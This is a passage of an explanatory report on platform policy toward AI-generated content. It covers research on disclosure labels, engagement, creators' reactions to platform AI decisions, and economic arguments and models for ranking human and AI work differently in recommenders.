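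The model also assumes a weak detector, with 60% accuracy. In the first column, raising accuracy to 95% would shrink the platform's gain from mandatory disclosure from 3% to about 0.2%, because a detector that good already reveals almost everything a creator could declare. In this model, mandatory disclosure most helps platforms that cannot detect AI well, such as those whose uploads mix human and AI work or come from unfamiliar generators.

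## How do audiences and creators react to labels and restrictions?

Wu and colleagues' model assumes that viewers value AI work less when it is labeled. Experiments and field data support that assumption, but the measured effect is fairly small. Labeled TikTok posts, for example, lost about 7% of their engagement. Human artists have reacted more strongly to platforms' decisions about AI. Uploads to two art platforms fell by an estimated 10% to 45% after the platforms launched their own image generators.

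### Labels and belief

In mid-2024, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt showed a news article to 3,861 British adults for *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025). Earlier experiments mostly used volunteers from online panels, but this sample came from randomly drawn addresses, so the results should apply to the British public more generally.

The article looked like a BBC News page and was about universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone. For a randomly chosen half of the readers, it ended with an "AI" icon and a sentence stating that ChatGPT had generated the article. All the readers then answered four questions.

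| What people rated | Scale | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the article | 5 points | −0.163 |
| Interest in learning more about the policy | 4 points | −0.096 |
| Support for the policy | 5 points | −0.022 (not significant) |
| Concern about misinformation in online news | 5 points | −0.014 (not significant) |

The drop in perceived accuracy is about what would result if one reader in six had rated the article a point lower.

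Before the article, a random half of the participants also read a short introduction to generative AI. It weakened the label's effect on perceived accuracy by 0.16 points, although Wang and colleagues had expected it to strengthen the effect. The label lowered perceived accuracy by roughly 0.24 points without the introduction and 0.08 with it. Some of this effect probably came from unfamiliarity with AI, since only 7% of British people used ChatGPT weekly at the time. Wendel reports that 49% of people in an eight-country survey were using AI at least weekly by late 2026, so the effect may be smaller now.

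The lack of any effect on policy support matches the result of another experiment. Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-generated content may not change its persuasiveness* describes a study in which more than 1,500 people read AI-generated policy messages. Some were told that an AI had written the messages, some that a human expert had, and some nothing about the author. The labels changed who people thought had written the messages but not how persuasive they found them.

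In *Implied Authenticity Effect*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) tested labels in a setting closer to a feed. In April 2025 they showed 877 Instagram users in Germany 12 mock posts, mostly on politics. Six had real news photographs and six had images that AI had generated or altered. One group saw no labels. In the other two groups, a random three of the six AI images carried a label reading either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants rated whether each event had really happened, on a scale that the researchers converted to 0–1.

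Both labels lowered ratings of AI images by about 0.09, or 0.27 standard deviations. The wording made no measurable difference, which suggests people treat any such label as a general warning.

Images without a label became slightly more believable, gaining 0.019 on the same scale. Presumably, people who see labels on some images assume that the rest are real. Real photographs gained 0.024, so photographers may benefit a little from labels on other people's posts. Unlabelled AI images gained 0.011, but the study had too few participants to tell whether that gain was due to chance.

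Any such gain would matter because platforms miss many AI images. If a platform labelled 14% of them, as Instagram did in Indicator's audit, and the German estimates applied, the labelled images would lower the average believability of AI images by about 0.013, while the unlabelled ones would raise it by about 0.009. The net effect would be almost zero, although the increase from unlabelled images would probably also be smaller with so few labels.

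The participants knew their task was to judge whether events were real. People seldom ask that question when they listen to a song or watch a cartoon, so for entertainment, their reactions in real feeds are better evidence.

### Labels and engagement

*Made with AI* (Carney, Riveros and Tully, 2024) measures how audiences respond to AI disclosure by comparing TikTok posts from before and after the platform made it mandatory. The study, published in the *Journal of Consumer Research* in 2026, covers 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts, according to *"Made with AI" gets lower engagement*, a summary in the Science Says newsletter. Sherlock Comms' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?* reports that posts disclosing AI use got 7% to 8% fewer likes than comparable posts that didn't, and about 7% less engagement overall.

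Creators who follow a disclosure rule may differ from those who ignore it, which could distort comparisons of their engagement. But Carney and colleagues also found lower engagement with disclosed content in eight preregistered experiments, so disclosure itself probably causes at least part of the gap.

A label that reduces likes and replies by 7% can affect a video's ranking even if the platform applies no penalty. The hypothetical AI-generated video that scored 0.073 under X's published weights would fall to about 0.067 if it lost 7% of its likes and replies and its reports stayed the same. This is equivalent to multiplying its score by about 0.92. It would still rank above the human-made video, which scored 0.063. A label alone would change the order only if the two scores were already close.

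Other field evidence is mixed. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), an audit of search results, found no significant difference in engagement between labelled and unlabelled AI content on TikTok, and no strong link between labels and search position. An audit like this covers far fewer posts than the 1.1 million above, and like counts vary so much that it could easily miss a 7% gap.

*The Impact of AIGC Disclosure Policy on Video Consumption and User Engagement* (Li, Dang and colleagues, 2025) found that plays and likes of AI videos fell after a video platform introduced a disclosure policy. But labelled AI videos got more engagement than unlabelled ones, whether the creator or the platform had added the label. Li and colleagues suggest that openness reduces distrust. Creators who disclose AI use may also make better videos or have more loyal followers, which these preliminary results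 do not yet rule out.

Audiences also react to how much of the work AI did. Copenhagen Business School's *AI labels reduce social media engagement* tested identical content under different labels. Engagement fell substantially when the label described the content as fully AI-generated, and significantly less when it described it as AI-enhanced. The drop was largest for emotional content. Disclosing AI's role late improved people's emotional response to AI-enhanced content but not to AI-generated content. Audiences therefore seem to apply something like the sliding factor m(i) = 1 − d·a(i) themselves when the label specifies how much AI did. A single "made with AI" notice leaves this out, so a photographer who used AI to extend a sky may lose as much engagement as someone who generated the whole image from a prompt.

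*Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) warns that lower engagement could discourage creators from disclosing. The loss is small enough that a platform could outweigh it by penalizing undeclared posts. If 7% less engagement means about 7% less reach, and the platform catches 14% of undeclared posts, creators keep more reach on average by disclosing once a caught post loses more than half its reach. Meta's rule, which can remove a post from recommendations entirely, probably causes a loss that large for accounts that rely on recommendations to reach strangers.

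### What listeners say and what they play

Surveys suggest a much stronger dislike of AI content than engagement data do. For Deezer's November 2026 survey, the polling company Ipsos questioned 9,000 people in eight countries, including 6,672 who use music streaming services. Wendel reports these results:

| Statement | Share who agree | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Both fully AI-generated and AI-assisted music should carry clear labels | 80% | Everyone |
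| Fully AI-generated music threatens artists' livelihoods | 69% | Everyone |
| I want to know when my service recommends fully AI-generated music | 72% | Streaming users |
| Fully AI-generated tracks don't belong in the main charts beside human music | 60% | Streaming users |
| I would like to filter out fully AI-generated music | 41% | Streaming users |
| I would listen to it at least once out of curiosity | 61% | Streaming users |

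Support falls as the measure gets stricter. Almost twice as many people want labels as want a filter, though only streaming users answered the question about filters. Many listeners may want to know about AI music without wanting to avoid it. Respondents also give up nothing by asking for a label. Deezer, which commissioned the survey, sells its detection technology to other companies.

The survey found that 74% of streaming users think their playlists contain no fully AI-generated music. Deezer contrasts this with the 57% of its newcomers who had at least one such track. The two figures come from different groups, but if they applied to the same people, between 31% and 57% would have AI tracks without realising it.

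This shows that some AI tracks are good enough for people to save when nothing identifies them as AI. It doesn't show that people secretly like AI music, since most of these listeners apparently didn't know they had saved any. The TikTok data are better evidence of what people prefer, because viewers could see the disclosure, and most of those who would have liked a post without it still did. But a like takes only one tap on a post already on the screen, and someone may like an AI video and still object to a feed full of them.

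### Two art platforms, two decisions

On February 22, 2023, Graffiti Kingdom, a Chinese community for original illustration, banned AI-generated art. On March 6, Lofter, a larger Chinese site for art, writing and fan work, launched an AI generator for profile pictures. Hongxian Huang, Runshan Fu and Anindya Ghose of New York University studied both episodes in *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior*.

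Each platform's decision affected all its users on the same day, so there was no unexposed group to compare them with. The researchers instead compared creators with people who had joined three to seven months earlier, matching them by time since joining. For example, someone who had been on Lofter for a year when the generator launched was compared with people who had reached one year in the autumn of 2022. The table gives the estimated effects in the first three months.

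| | Lofter (launched a generator) | Graffiti Kingdom (banned AI art) |
|---|---|---|
| Creators studied | 140,061 | 24,178 |
| Uploads, logarithmic measure | −9%, −16%, −16% | +1.7%, +1.5%, +0.6% |
| Uploads, Poisson model | −23%, −45%, −44% | +19%, +13%, −7% |
| Share of creators who posted anything, in percentage points | −2.8, −6.5, −6.6 | +1.6, +1.4, +0.9 |

The two estimates for uploads differ because most creators post nothing in a typical month, so the logarithmic measure understates percentage changes, as in the Upwork studies. The Poisson model estimates the change in the average number of uploads, so prolific creators count for more. Uploads to Lofter fell substantially by either measure.

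The gain in uploads on Graffiti Kingdom is smaller and less certain. By the third month, neither measure showed a significant rise. Fu told an industry audience that the boost lasted about two months, according to Marketing Science Institute's *Adopt AI Too Fast, Lose Your Best Creators* (2026). The paper's six-month analysis, which uses a slightly different comparison group, finds uploads 2% to 3% higher in every month. Both estimates may understate the response of human artists, because the ban also removed AI pictures from the count.

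On Lofter, activity fell most among popular creators, creators who also posted on other platforms, and creators who had expressed dislike of AI. Because popular creators have more viewers, the drop in uploads probably understates what viewers lost.

### Did creators react to the tool or to the platform's stance?

The NYU researchers argue that creators were responding to what they inferred from each decision about the platform's commitment to human artists. Lofter's tool is unlikely to have taken much work from them. The day after the launch, Lofter announced that it would restrict the tool to profile pictures and stop users from downloading or publishing the results. It took the tool offline a day later, but uploads stayed lower for at least six months.

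Creators' complaints fit this reading. The Marketing Science Institute reports that only 7% concerned how the tool worked, while the rest were about broader worries such as being replaced, poor quality and copyright. According to NYU Stern's summary, the researchers conclude that what platforms say about training data, attribution and pay can influence whether creators stay.

The comparison creators reached the same point in their membership months earlier, so anything that discouraged artists everywhere in spring 2023 would look like an effect of Lofter's launch. The rapid spread of new image generators at the time may have done so. Activity on Graffiti Kingdom rose in the same months, so general discouragement is unlikely to explain the whole decline, but one other platform is limited evidence.

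A simpler possible explanation for the lasting decline is that some artists moved to another site during the protest and stayed there out of habit, having no reason to return once the tool had gone. The larger cuts among people who already posted elsewhere also fit this explanation. The stance would then explain only their initial departure.

### DreamUp on DeviantArt

On November 11, 2022, DeviantArt launched an image generator called DreamUp and made all artwork on the site available for AI training unless artists opted out. After protests, it reversed that default within two days. *Hiding From Generative AI* (Lin, 2024) compared 4,388 digital artists with 559 makers of jewellery, dolls and other crafts, whose work an image generator cannot easily replace. None of them used AI, and DeviantArt had featured all of them before 2021.

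The digital artists posted 21% fewer works after the launch, relative to the craft artists. Lin's other specifications give falls of 10% to 19%, and one of them is not statistically significant. Craft artists posted slightly more after the launch, perhaps to compete for attention with the new AI pictures, and that increase would widen the gap. But the data leave out artists who deleted their accounts before Lin collected it, so the real loss may be larger.

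Lin also followed 1,467 of the artists on Instagram. Their posting there did not change significantly, while their DeviantArt uploads fell by about 24%, though the smaller sample makes that estimate imprecise. The artists were apparently still making art but posting less of it on DeviantArt. Competition from image generators in general would probably have reduced their posts on both sites.

Lin attributes the fall to worries about copyright and AI training. But DeviantArt launched the generator and opened its artists' work to training on the same day, so her data cannot separate reactions to training from reactions to the platform's support for AI. Artists also withdrew from Lofter, which said its tool used open-source data and not its users' work. This is weak evidence that training was not the only concern, since some artists may not have believed Lofter.

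Unlike on Lofter, the best artists on DeviantArt did not withdraw more than others, and individual artists did not hold back their best pieces. One reason may be that Lin sampled only artists good enough for DeviantArt to feature, so they differed less from one another than Lofter's users did.

About 11% of the artists in Lin's full sample adopted AI, and the adopters who were already on the site posted 55% to 60% more. A platform that tracks only total uploads may therefore not notice a withdrawal by human artists.

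### The missing evidence on recommendations

Neither Lofter nor DeviantArt was testing a change in ranking, and Graffiti Kingdom's ban went further than exclusion from recommendations. There seems to be no published estimate of how exclusion rules such as Deezer's or Snapchat's affect human creators' income or output.

The nearest evidence comes from Pixiv, where Kim and colleagues measured the 10% fall in illustrators' uploads. *Understanding the Impact of AI Generated Content on Social Media* (2024) reports that the number of new creators recovered after Pixiv tightened its AI rules in May 2023. The study has no comparison group, so the rules may not have caused the recovery. Pixiv also introduced several restrictions together, which makes it hard to attribute the recovery to any one of them.

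Excluding AI-generated content could help human creators by giving them more exposure and by showing that the platform values them. Researchers could separate these effects by comparing categories. If a video platform excluded AI-generated content in every category, makers of cooking videos and animations would receive the same message, but those in the category with more AI videos would gain more exposure. Any extra rise in their views, income and uploads compared with the other category would be an estimate of the effect of the added exposure.

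Excluding AI content from recommendations might have only a small effect on human creators' income, and one that is hard to detect. In Reimers and Waldfogel's model of the book market, AI titles took about 5% of human authors' sales in 2025, so removing every AI title would recover only those sales. Excluding the titles from recommendations but leaving them on sale would recover less. Detecting the effect would require income records from many creators, which platforms hold and rarely share.

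Two experiments may soon provide some evidence. Deng and Qian (2026) registered a randomised trial, *An Economic Experimental Study on the Impact of AI Tags*, on the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu, comparing four versions of an AI label with a control group. It will measure credibility and engagement but not effects on human writers' earnings. Tidal's coming deletion of fully AI-generated tracks would allow a before-and-after comparison of human musicians' plays. But few of those tracks had any recent plays, so removing them will free up very little exposure for human musicians, and a small effect would be weak evidence about services where people do listen to AI music.

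## What are the arguments for and against unequal treatment?

Without estimates of how much exclusion rules help human creators, people argue about them mostly on principle. Even if AI-generated content does cause harm, that may justify a label, an upload limit or a payment rather than lower ranking.

### Users who care who made it

People can care who made a work even when they can't tell from the work itself. In 1945 the Dutch painter Han van Meegeren confessed that he had forged a "Vermeer" that a Rotterdam museum had bought as a masterpiece. The picture looked the same, but it lost most of its value. Someone who loves a song partly because a person wrote it about her own life has a similar preference. A recommender that learns from clicks and listening time can't detect this preference if listeners don't know which songs are AI-generated.

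Since January 2025, the Authors Guild, a US writers' organisation, has appealed to this preference by letting authors certify their books as "Human Authored". *Dream machine* (2026) reports that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said in January 2026 that the platform should focus on "fingerprinting real media" instead of tracking AI-generated content. It argues that proof of human authorship is becoming the most valuable signal online.

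It is less clear how much people care. In Deezer's November 2026 survey, 80% of people wanted labels on AI music, but only 41% of streaming users wanted a filter. On TikTok, disclosing AI use reduced engagement by about 7%. These figures support labels and optional filters, but they are a poor basis for a penalty that applies to everyone, including the majority who did not ask for a filter.

Viewers respond less to items labelled as AI-generated, which already lowers those items' scores, so adding a penalty may also count the same dislike twice. This depends on users noticing the label. Gao and colleagues recommend more prominent labels on platforms for creative work than elsewhere.

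### The time that mass uploads take

An uploader doesn't compensate strangers for the time they spend skipping a bad video. Suppose an account posts 200 generated videos a day, and the platform tests each one on 100 viewers, who give up after three seconds. Together, the viewers lose almost 17 hours a day to videos that perhaps took the uploader an hour's work.

Zhang treats attention as a common resource that each uploader uses up without considering the others. In that model, AI output can make people worse off even if every copyright question is resolved, because the harm comes from volume. In *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI*, Zhang and Zhang (2025) explain why most of the extra content would be poor. They assume that AI can replace human labour in low-quality work but only supports it in high-quality work, so the cost of producing poor content falls much more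 than the cost of producing good content.

This argument applies to anything people upload in bulk. A person who reposts the same clip 200 times wastes as much time as the AI account, while someone who spends a month on one AI-generated film wastes very little. Ranking also reduces some of the harm, as it did on the Chinese video channel, so the remaining harm is mainly the time lost to trial exposure. The argument therefore justifies limiting uploads or trial exposure per account, regardless of whether a person or AI made the items.

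### Who will supply new human work for AI models?

AI developers need human work to train on, and models that train on their own output can deteriorate. If AI-generated content drives people out of creative work, future models may be worse for everyone who uses them. No single platform has much reason to prevent this. Suppose that favouring human work costs a video platform $1 million a year in lost viewing and produces new material worth $5 million a year to all AI developers combined. If the platform's own AI business captures a tenth of that benefit, the platform has a net loss of $500,000 a year.

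*Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi et al., 2026) models how an AI company pays for human work. In the model, each creator's work is an imperfect guide to what users want, and more effort makes it more accurate. If the company can train on the work for free, creators earn nothing and make no effort.

Giving creators the right to sell their work individually doesn't solve the problem either, because a single large buyer sets the price. Suppose a creator's work overlaps with nobody else's, each unit of effort adds 1 to the company's revenue, and h units cost the creator (c/2)·h². The net benefit to society, h − (c/2)·h², is largest at h = 1/c. But the creator supplies h units only at a price of c·h each, so the company pays c·h² in total. Its profit, h − c·h², is largest at h = 1/(2c), so it buys half as much effort as would be best for society.

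Creators who follow common trends do better than original ones. In a large market, each trend-following creator makes about 79% of the effort that would be best for society, compared with 50% for an original creator. Trend-followers' work overlaps, so when all of them do less, what remains becomes more valuable to the company. Dai and colleagues call this gap an originality penalty. They propose an intermediary that would bargain for creators collectively and reward original work, but their analysis assumes that the intermediary has full information about everyone.

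Favouring human work in rankings would protect the supply of AI training material only indirectly. Feeds reward what holds viewers' attention, which may have little to do with what improves an AI system. Favouring all human work equally would also give a trend-follower the same boost as an original artist. In the theoretical model, people who rely on AI tools make more uniform work, which then weakens the next generation of AI. Down-ranking fully generated items would not stop this, because most platform rules exempt AI-assisted work.

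The need for new human work probably also varies by subject. A model can't write about next year's news or slang without new material, but its training data may already include enough landscape photographs. If the argument is sound, it supports payments from AI developers, or a duty on all platforms, more than a penalty by one platform.

### A model of competition between people and AI

Whether human creators would actually leave is the subject of Yao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition*. In their model, each creator chooses how much work x to make, counting quality as well as quantity. The total for all human creators on a topic is s. Each AI producer learns from that work and makes α·s^b, where α measures how efficiently the AI uses data and b, between 0 and 1, how fast it improves with more. Views grow with human work, as μ·s^g, and each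 producer's share of them matches its share of all output. With m AI producers, a human creator's profit is

μ·s^g · x / (s + m·α·s^b) − c·x^ρ

The last term is the cost of making the work, which rises faster than output when ρ is above 1.

The next table applies the formula to many small human creators of equal ability. It uses the default settings from the paper's simulations (α = 1, b = 0.6, g = 0.1, ρ = 1.5) and scales human output and views so that each equals 100 without AI.

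| | No AI | One AI producer | Ten AI producers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human output | 100 | 90 | 43 |
| AI output | 0 | 15 | 96 |
| Human share of views | 100% | 86% | 31% |
| Total views | 100 | 99 | 92 |

In Yao and colleagues' model, human work survives because the AI depends on it. If human output halves, each AI producer's output falls by about a third. They prove that one AI producer competing with many people for a large audience can reduce total human output by at most a constant factor, which depends on α. They find this encouraging, but the factor can be large. With α at 10 and the other settings unchanged, their lower limit on human output is about one-ninth of the upper limit.

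The outlook is worse for individual creators if anyone can use AI for free. In the settings above, a small creator's costs use up about two-thirds of what her views are worth, so she gains by switching to AI if it would bring her more than a third of her present views. Yao and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, there is a stable outcome in which the people with the highest costs switch to AI and the most efficient keep working by hand. If the number of creators grows much faster than the audience, nearly everyone switches. People and AI coexist more easily when the audience is large relative to the number of creators and the AI uses data less efficiently.

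In the simulations, better AI lowers the total output of human creators, but the few who remain do better on average and sometimes earn more than AI users. When AI is strong enough, people also move from popular topics to niche ones. Some versions of the model have no stable outcome. In one example, a creator switches to AI, and a rival then produces less. The AI gets worse because it has less to learn from, so the first creator goes back to working by hand. The rival then takes up AI, and the cycle repeats.

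These predictions only partly match what has happened on real platforms. Sales of human-made images on the stock marketplace became more concentrated, and human output held up better in small markets. But the most productive 1% of illustrators on Pixiv cut their uploads more than most others, and hardly any established illustrators switched to AI.

### What later models change

Yao and colleagues' result comes mostly from the assumption that AI quality depends on current human work. A real image generator has learned from years of pictures from across the internet, so it doesn't get worse when illustrators leave one site. In Wu and colleagues' disclosure model, AI quality doesn't depend on human work, and once AI is good enough, nobody makes human work.

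The result also depends on how creators use AI. In Ohayon, Taitler and Ben-Porat's *Content Creation with Spillovers* (2026), AI lets creators reuse one another's work, so some may put in less effort and rely on everyone else's. Dividing attention in proportion to quality, much as Yao and colleagues do, then sometimes leads to no stable outcome. Giving each creator a share of attention that depends on their own quality, and not on their rivals', restores stability.

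*Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) models a platform where AI is free but produces some kinds of work far more often than others. Without intervention, most creators adopt AI, so the platform has too much work on some subjects and too little on others. A work's revenue depends on (p/q)^a, where p is the share of viewers interested in its subject, q is the amount of work on that subject, and a is between 0 and 1. If a is 0.5, a work on a subject with half as much content as its audience would justify earns about 41% more than normal. The paper shows that the platform can raise its own profit by paying extra for high-value work, without needing an AI detector.

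That would be a strong argument against origin rules, because it would help people who work by hand without anyone having to prove how they work. But in the model, AI users can't choose what the AI makes, while real users can ask for botanical drawings as soon as those pay more. The payment would then attract AI-generated drawings too, and the platform would again need a way to tell them from handmade ones.

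### Work that trained the models

Many creators object that AI companies trained on their work without permission or payment and now compete with them. In October 2024 thousands of artists and several of their unions, including the American Federation of Musicians, signed a statement calling unlicensed training "a major, unjust threat to the livelihoods of the people behind those works". Yao and colleagues recount that the record company Universal Music Group pulled its songs from TikTok in 2024, accusing the platform of being "flooded with AI-generated recordings" that diluted human musicians' royalties.

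Courts have not settled whether training without a licence is lawful. Dai and colleagues describe two US rulings from 2025. One judge allowed Anthropic to train on books it had bought but not on copies from pirate sites. Another accepted Meta's use of pirated books but stressed that better evidence from the writers suing Meta could have changed the result.

Even if creators are owed something, ranking AI-generated content lower is a poor way to compensate them. It would help a teenager who starts drawing tomorrow as much as an illustrator with thousands of pictures in the training data. Novelists whose books trained a chatbot would gain nothing from a change to a video feed. It would penalize people who use AI, not the companies that built it. The compensation argument also doesn't cover the output of a model whose developer paid for all its training data, so a rule based on that argument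 would have to distinguish between generators.

Paying creators for training data fits the complaint better, but it can unexpectedly increase their displacement by AI. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor, Yao and colleagues, 2026) models a platform that sells work by two creators, one better than the other, alongside output from its own AI. The AI needs both creators' work as training data, and it loses a creator's data if she leaves.

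Suppose the weaker creator keeps 30% of her sales and needs $30 a month to stay. If the platform doesn't pay for training data, it must keep her sales at $100 or more, so it prices her work low enough to sell. Now suppose it must give creators 30% of its AI revenue, split equally between the two of them. Once AI sales reach $200, her half of that share is $30, and she stays even if nobody buys her pictures. The platform can then raise the price of human work and steer buyers towards AI. In the model she loses all her sales, although the AI is no better or cheaper than before.

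Both creators earn more than they would without compensation, while buyers and the platform lose. Whether this counts as success depends on whether the aim is to protect creators' income or their audience. The result is weaker when AI takes a lot of effort to steer, because buyers then go back to human work. The result also depends on the platform's AI being unable to attract paying customers without data from the platform's own creators. A platform that can license a good general model would have less reason to keep those creators' sales up.

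### Human-made culture as something to support

Governments already favour some cultural works because of where they come from. Since 2018, EU law has required video-on-demand services to fill at least 30% of their catalogues with European works and to display them prominently. A French law of 1994 requires at least 40% of the songs that radio stations play at busy times to be in French. The reasoning is that a culture has value beyond what individuals choose to watch or hear, and that it may shrink if cheaper imports take most of the audience. The same reasoning could support favouring human work over AI-generated content.

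A quota works like a cap in a recommender. It fixes a share, leaves the choice of individual works to viewers and programmers, and doesn't require anyone to show that the excluded works are bad.

The comparison is weaker on whether a quota is needed. Human output has fallen on image platforms, but the number of non-AI tracks Deezer receives each day and the number of new books without AI text have stayed fairly steady. For music and books, a quota would protect against a decline in output that hasn't happened yet. A platform could adopt a quota that takes effect only if the human share of recommendations falls below a set level.

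Some French radio stations met the country's quota for French-language songs by playing the same few hits again and again. In 2016 parliament changed the law so that once a station's ten most-played French-language songs make up more than half of its French-language plays, the excess no longer counts toward the quota. A quota for human work could similarly send most of the extra exposure to creators who are already famous.

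Legislatures set broadcasting quotas in public and can repeal them. A platform that introduced its own quotas would make cultural policy for millions of users who cannot vote on it. If the argument is sound, it justifies a minimum for human work in recommendations, preferably set by a public body.

### Ranking by what users value

Opponents of unequal treatment appeal to viewers' preferences. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026) reports that Jagjit Chawla, a Facebook vice president of product, has said that Facebook treats AI slop the same as human-made content. The recommender shows more of it to people who like it and less to people who don't. The paper objects that this leaves curation to users, because any like or share counts as a request for more.

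Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026) offer a broader defence in *Why Slop Matters*, arguing that "people want more content than humans can supply". Many subjects have too few fans to justify the effort of a person making something about them, but AI makes even tiny audiences worth serving. The estimated 7% gain to readers from AI-generated books gives this argument some support.

Not all of their examples need a recommender. A realistic picture of yourself walking on the moon mostly interests you and your friends, who would still see it if the platform stopped recommending it to strangers. An animation about a rare hobby does need one, because the hobby's few fans live all over the world and may never search for it. Excluding it from recommendations would be a loss to them, with little benefit to anyone else.

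The argument for ranking everything by the same rule also assumes that predicted engagement measures what users value. People click on things they later regret, and they can't object to an item's origin if they don't know it. If the objective measured satisfaction well and users could see where items came from, the argument would be strong, though it would still leave out harms to people other than the viewer, such as lost training material.

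### Where to draw the line

Critics argue that any rule based on origin will be arbitrary, because people use AI in so many ways that any boundary will separate some nearly identical works. A broad definition of AI-generated content also catches people who did most of the work themselves, such as a historian who uses a synthetic voice or a photographer who extends a sky with AI.

Some work is clearly human or clearly AI-generated, even though the boundary between the two is vague. Countries with broadcasting quotas have had to decide what counts as local, which can be just as difficult. For decades, Canadian radio rules counted a song as Canadian if it met at least two of four conditions, concerning the music, the artist, the performance and the lyrics. A platform could adopt and publish a similar test for human work. A songwriter who sings her own words and melody over a generated backing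 track would easily qualify.

A line between AI-generated and human work is a bigger problem when people can easily get around it. If a platform reduces exposure only for fully generated songs, a producer can hum one bar into a microphone and claim to be a co-author. A stricter line would catch more of these producers but also more people who used AI for small tasks. If the main worry is that any line is arbitrary, a platform should reserve severe measures for fully generated work, accept some evasion and use detailed labels for everything else. Gao and colleagues found that the disclosure rules they studied cover only whether content involves AI, which isn't enough information for such labels.

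### People whom AI helps to create

AI lets people make things without training, money or physical ability. In September 2024, National Novel Writing Month, a US nonprofit that ran an annual writing challenge, said that condemning AI outright had "classist and ableist undertones". Many writers disagreed strongly, and the novelist Daniel José Older resigned from its writers' board.

A stroke in 2013 left the country singer Randy Travis barely able to speak or sing. In 2024 he released a new song. Another singer recorded the vocal, and AI used Travis's old recordings to make it sound like him. A rule against fully generated music wouldn't affect the song, because people wrote, sang and edited it, but an automatic detector might flag the voice.

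Someone whose muscle disease limits her to typing short instructions has less protection, because her pictures would count as fully generated. A platform could exempt disabled creators, but they would have to tell a company about their health to get the same reach as everyone else.

Under unequal treatment, people can still make AI-generated work, but they can lose their audience. On Pixiv, people who joined after NovelAI's image generator launched made about 90% of the AI-generated pictures, so a rule there that treated such pictures differently would mainly affect newcomers. Some of them were probably making pictures for the first time, though we can't tell how many from Pixiv's data.

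Large volumes of AI-generated content can also shut newcomers out, because platforms may respond by protecting established accounts. Zou and Xu mention a science-fiction magazine that blocked more than 500 AI-generated spam submissions in the first 20 days of February 2023. An unpublished writer with a good story then had a harder time getting an editor's attention. Newcomers' need for access is therefore an argument against excluding content because AI made it, and for reserving some trial exposure for new accounts.

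### Earlier resistance to new tools

One argument against protecting today's artists from AI is that it would repeat the mistake of critics who dismissed earlier popular and mechanical art. In 1859 the poet Charles Baudelaire called photography "art's most mortal enemy". Kommers and colleagues recall that in 1939 the critic Clement Greenberg dismissed commercial culture as kitsch, including the popular songs of Tin Pan Alley and the paintings of Norman Rockwell. Many of those songs are now American classics, and Rockwell has his own museum.

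The comparison with photography counts against the claim that AI-generated content can never be good art. It is weaker against the other arguments for unequal treatment, which don't depend on the content's quality. Cameras also did not learn from painters' work, and no photographer could post thousands of portraits a day in a stranger's style.

Musicians' resistance to records had a more useful result. In 1942 the American Federation of Musicians, fearing that records would replace live performers, stopped its members from making them. The strike ended in 1944, after the major record companies agreed to pay royalties into a union fund that paid musicians to give free concerts. Records stayed on sale without restriction, and part of the money from them went to the musicians they threatened. A similar deal today would put a levy on AI companies or AI revenue and leave ranking unchanged.

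### Rules against spam and deception

If the problem is fake news photographs and endless copies, a platform can ban those directly and leave honest AI work alone. Mosseri, the head of Instagram, took roughly this position in a podcast interview in October 2026. According to 凤凰网's *Instagram负责人莫塞里：公众对AI的不满未来几年或将持续加剧* (2026), he said that Instagram doesn't treat content differently merely because its creator used AI, and that some AI-generated content is excellent, much of it is poor, and a complete ban is unrealistic. Hutchinson's *Instagram chief says stronger AI slop prevention is needed* (2026) reports that he also said the company was trying to combat the use of AI to copy content.

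Rules like these are well suited to the problems of wasted time and deception. They also spare human creators from being falsely accused of using AI. But they require a platform to judge what is original or worthwhile, and Mosseri admitted that Instagram still has trouble judging the quality of AI-generated content.

Spam rules don't cover a well-made, labeled AI song that draws listeners away from a human singer. If nobody owes that singer an audience, this is ordinary competition and no rule should stop it. Supporters of unequal treatment think society has a stake in whether she keeps singing. Their case for a rule based on a work's origin rests on the arguments about training and culture, because spam and deception rules already address the other concerns.

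### Platforms as judges

Many platforms also offer AI generators, which gives them a reason to favour content from their own. Snapchat, for example, gives special treatment to videos made with its tools. A platform could call a rival's output slop and its own a creative effect, and users could not easily check either description.

Support for equal treatment can be self-serving too. Chawla and Mosseri both work for Meta, which offers AI tools for making pictures and video and benefits when people post the results. They may still be right, and some supporters of unequal treatment also stand to gain from it. Deezer sells AI detectors, and Universal Music owns a huge catalogue that earns more when fewer new tracks compete with it.

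Mistrust of platforms is a reason to limit their discretion, whichever policy they choose. A platform could publish its definition of AI-generated content and apply it equally to every generator, including its own. Outside auditors could then submit matching clips from different tools and compare how many people the recommender shows each one to.

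## How could a recommender's objective take creators into account?

A platform could change its recommender's objective to penalize losing creators whom users value. This would help human creators without requiring the platform to identify AI-generated items. In simulations, such rankings usually keep more creators on the platform and leave users better off on average. AI channels that cost almost nothing to run would rarely need the help, so most of it would go to people. But the protection shrinks as AI-generated work gets closer to what users like best.

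### Why ranking by immediate response loses creators

A standard recommender scores each impression (one showing of one item to one user) by the user's predicted response. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) points out that common designs, and most of the simulators engineers use to test them, treat the pool of content as fixed. But the ranking affects what creators make and whether they stay. One more view may matter a great deal to a creator who is close to giving up, and the score doesn't account for this.

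Suppose a platform has two creators and twelve users, and shows each user one creator per round. Eight users value creator A at 10 and creator B at 9. The other four value B at 10 and A at 2. B quits after any round in which fewer than six users see B.

Ranking by immediate value sends the eight viewers who prefer A to A and the four who prefer B to B, for a total of 120. With only four viewers, B leaves. From then on everyone gets A, and the total is 88 (8 × 10 + 4 × 2). If the recommender instead sends two of the eight to B, B stays and the total is 118 (6 × 10 + 2 × 9 + 4 × 10).

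| | First round | Each later round | Total over ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank by immediate value | 120 | 88 | 912 |
| Send two of the eight to B | 118 | 118 | 1,180 |

The second policy gives users 2 fewer points in the first round and 30 more in every later round. A platform that compared the two policies for a single round would see only the 1.7% loss and would probably keep the first policy.

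### A minimum audience for each creator

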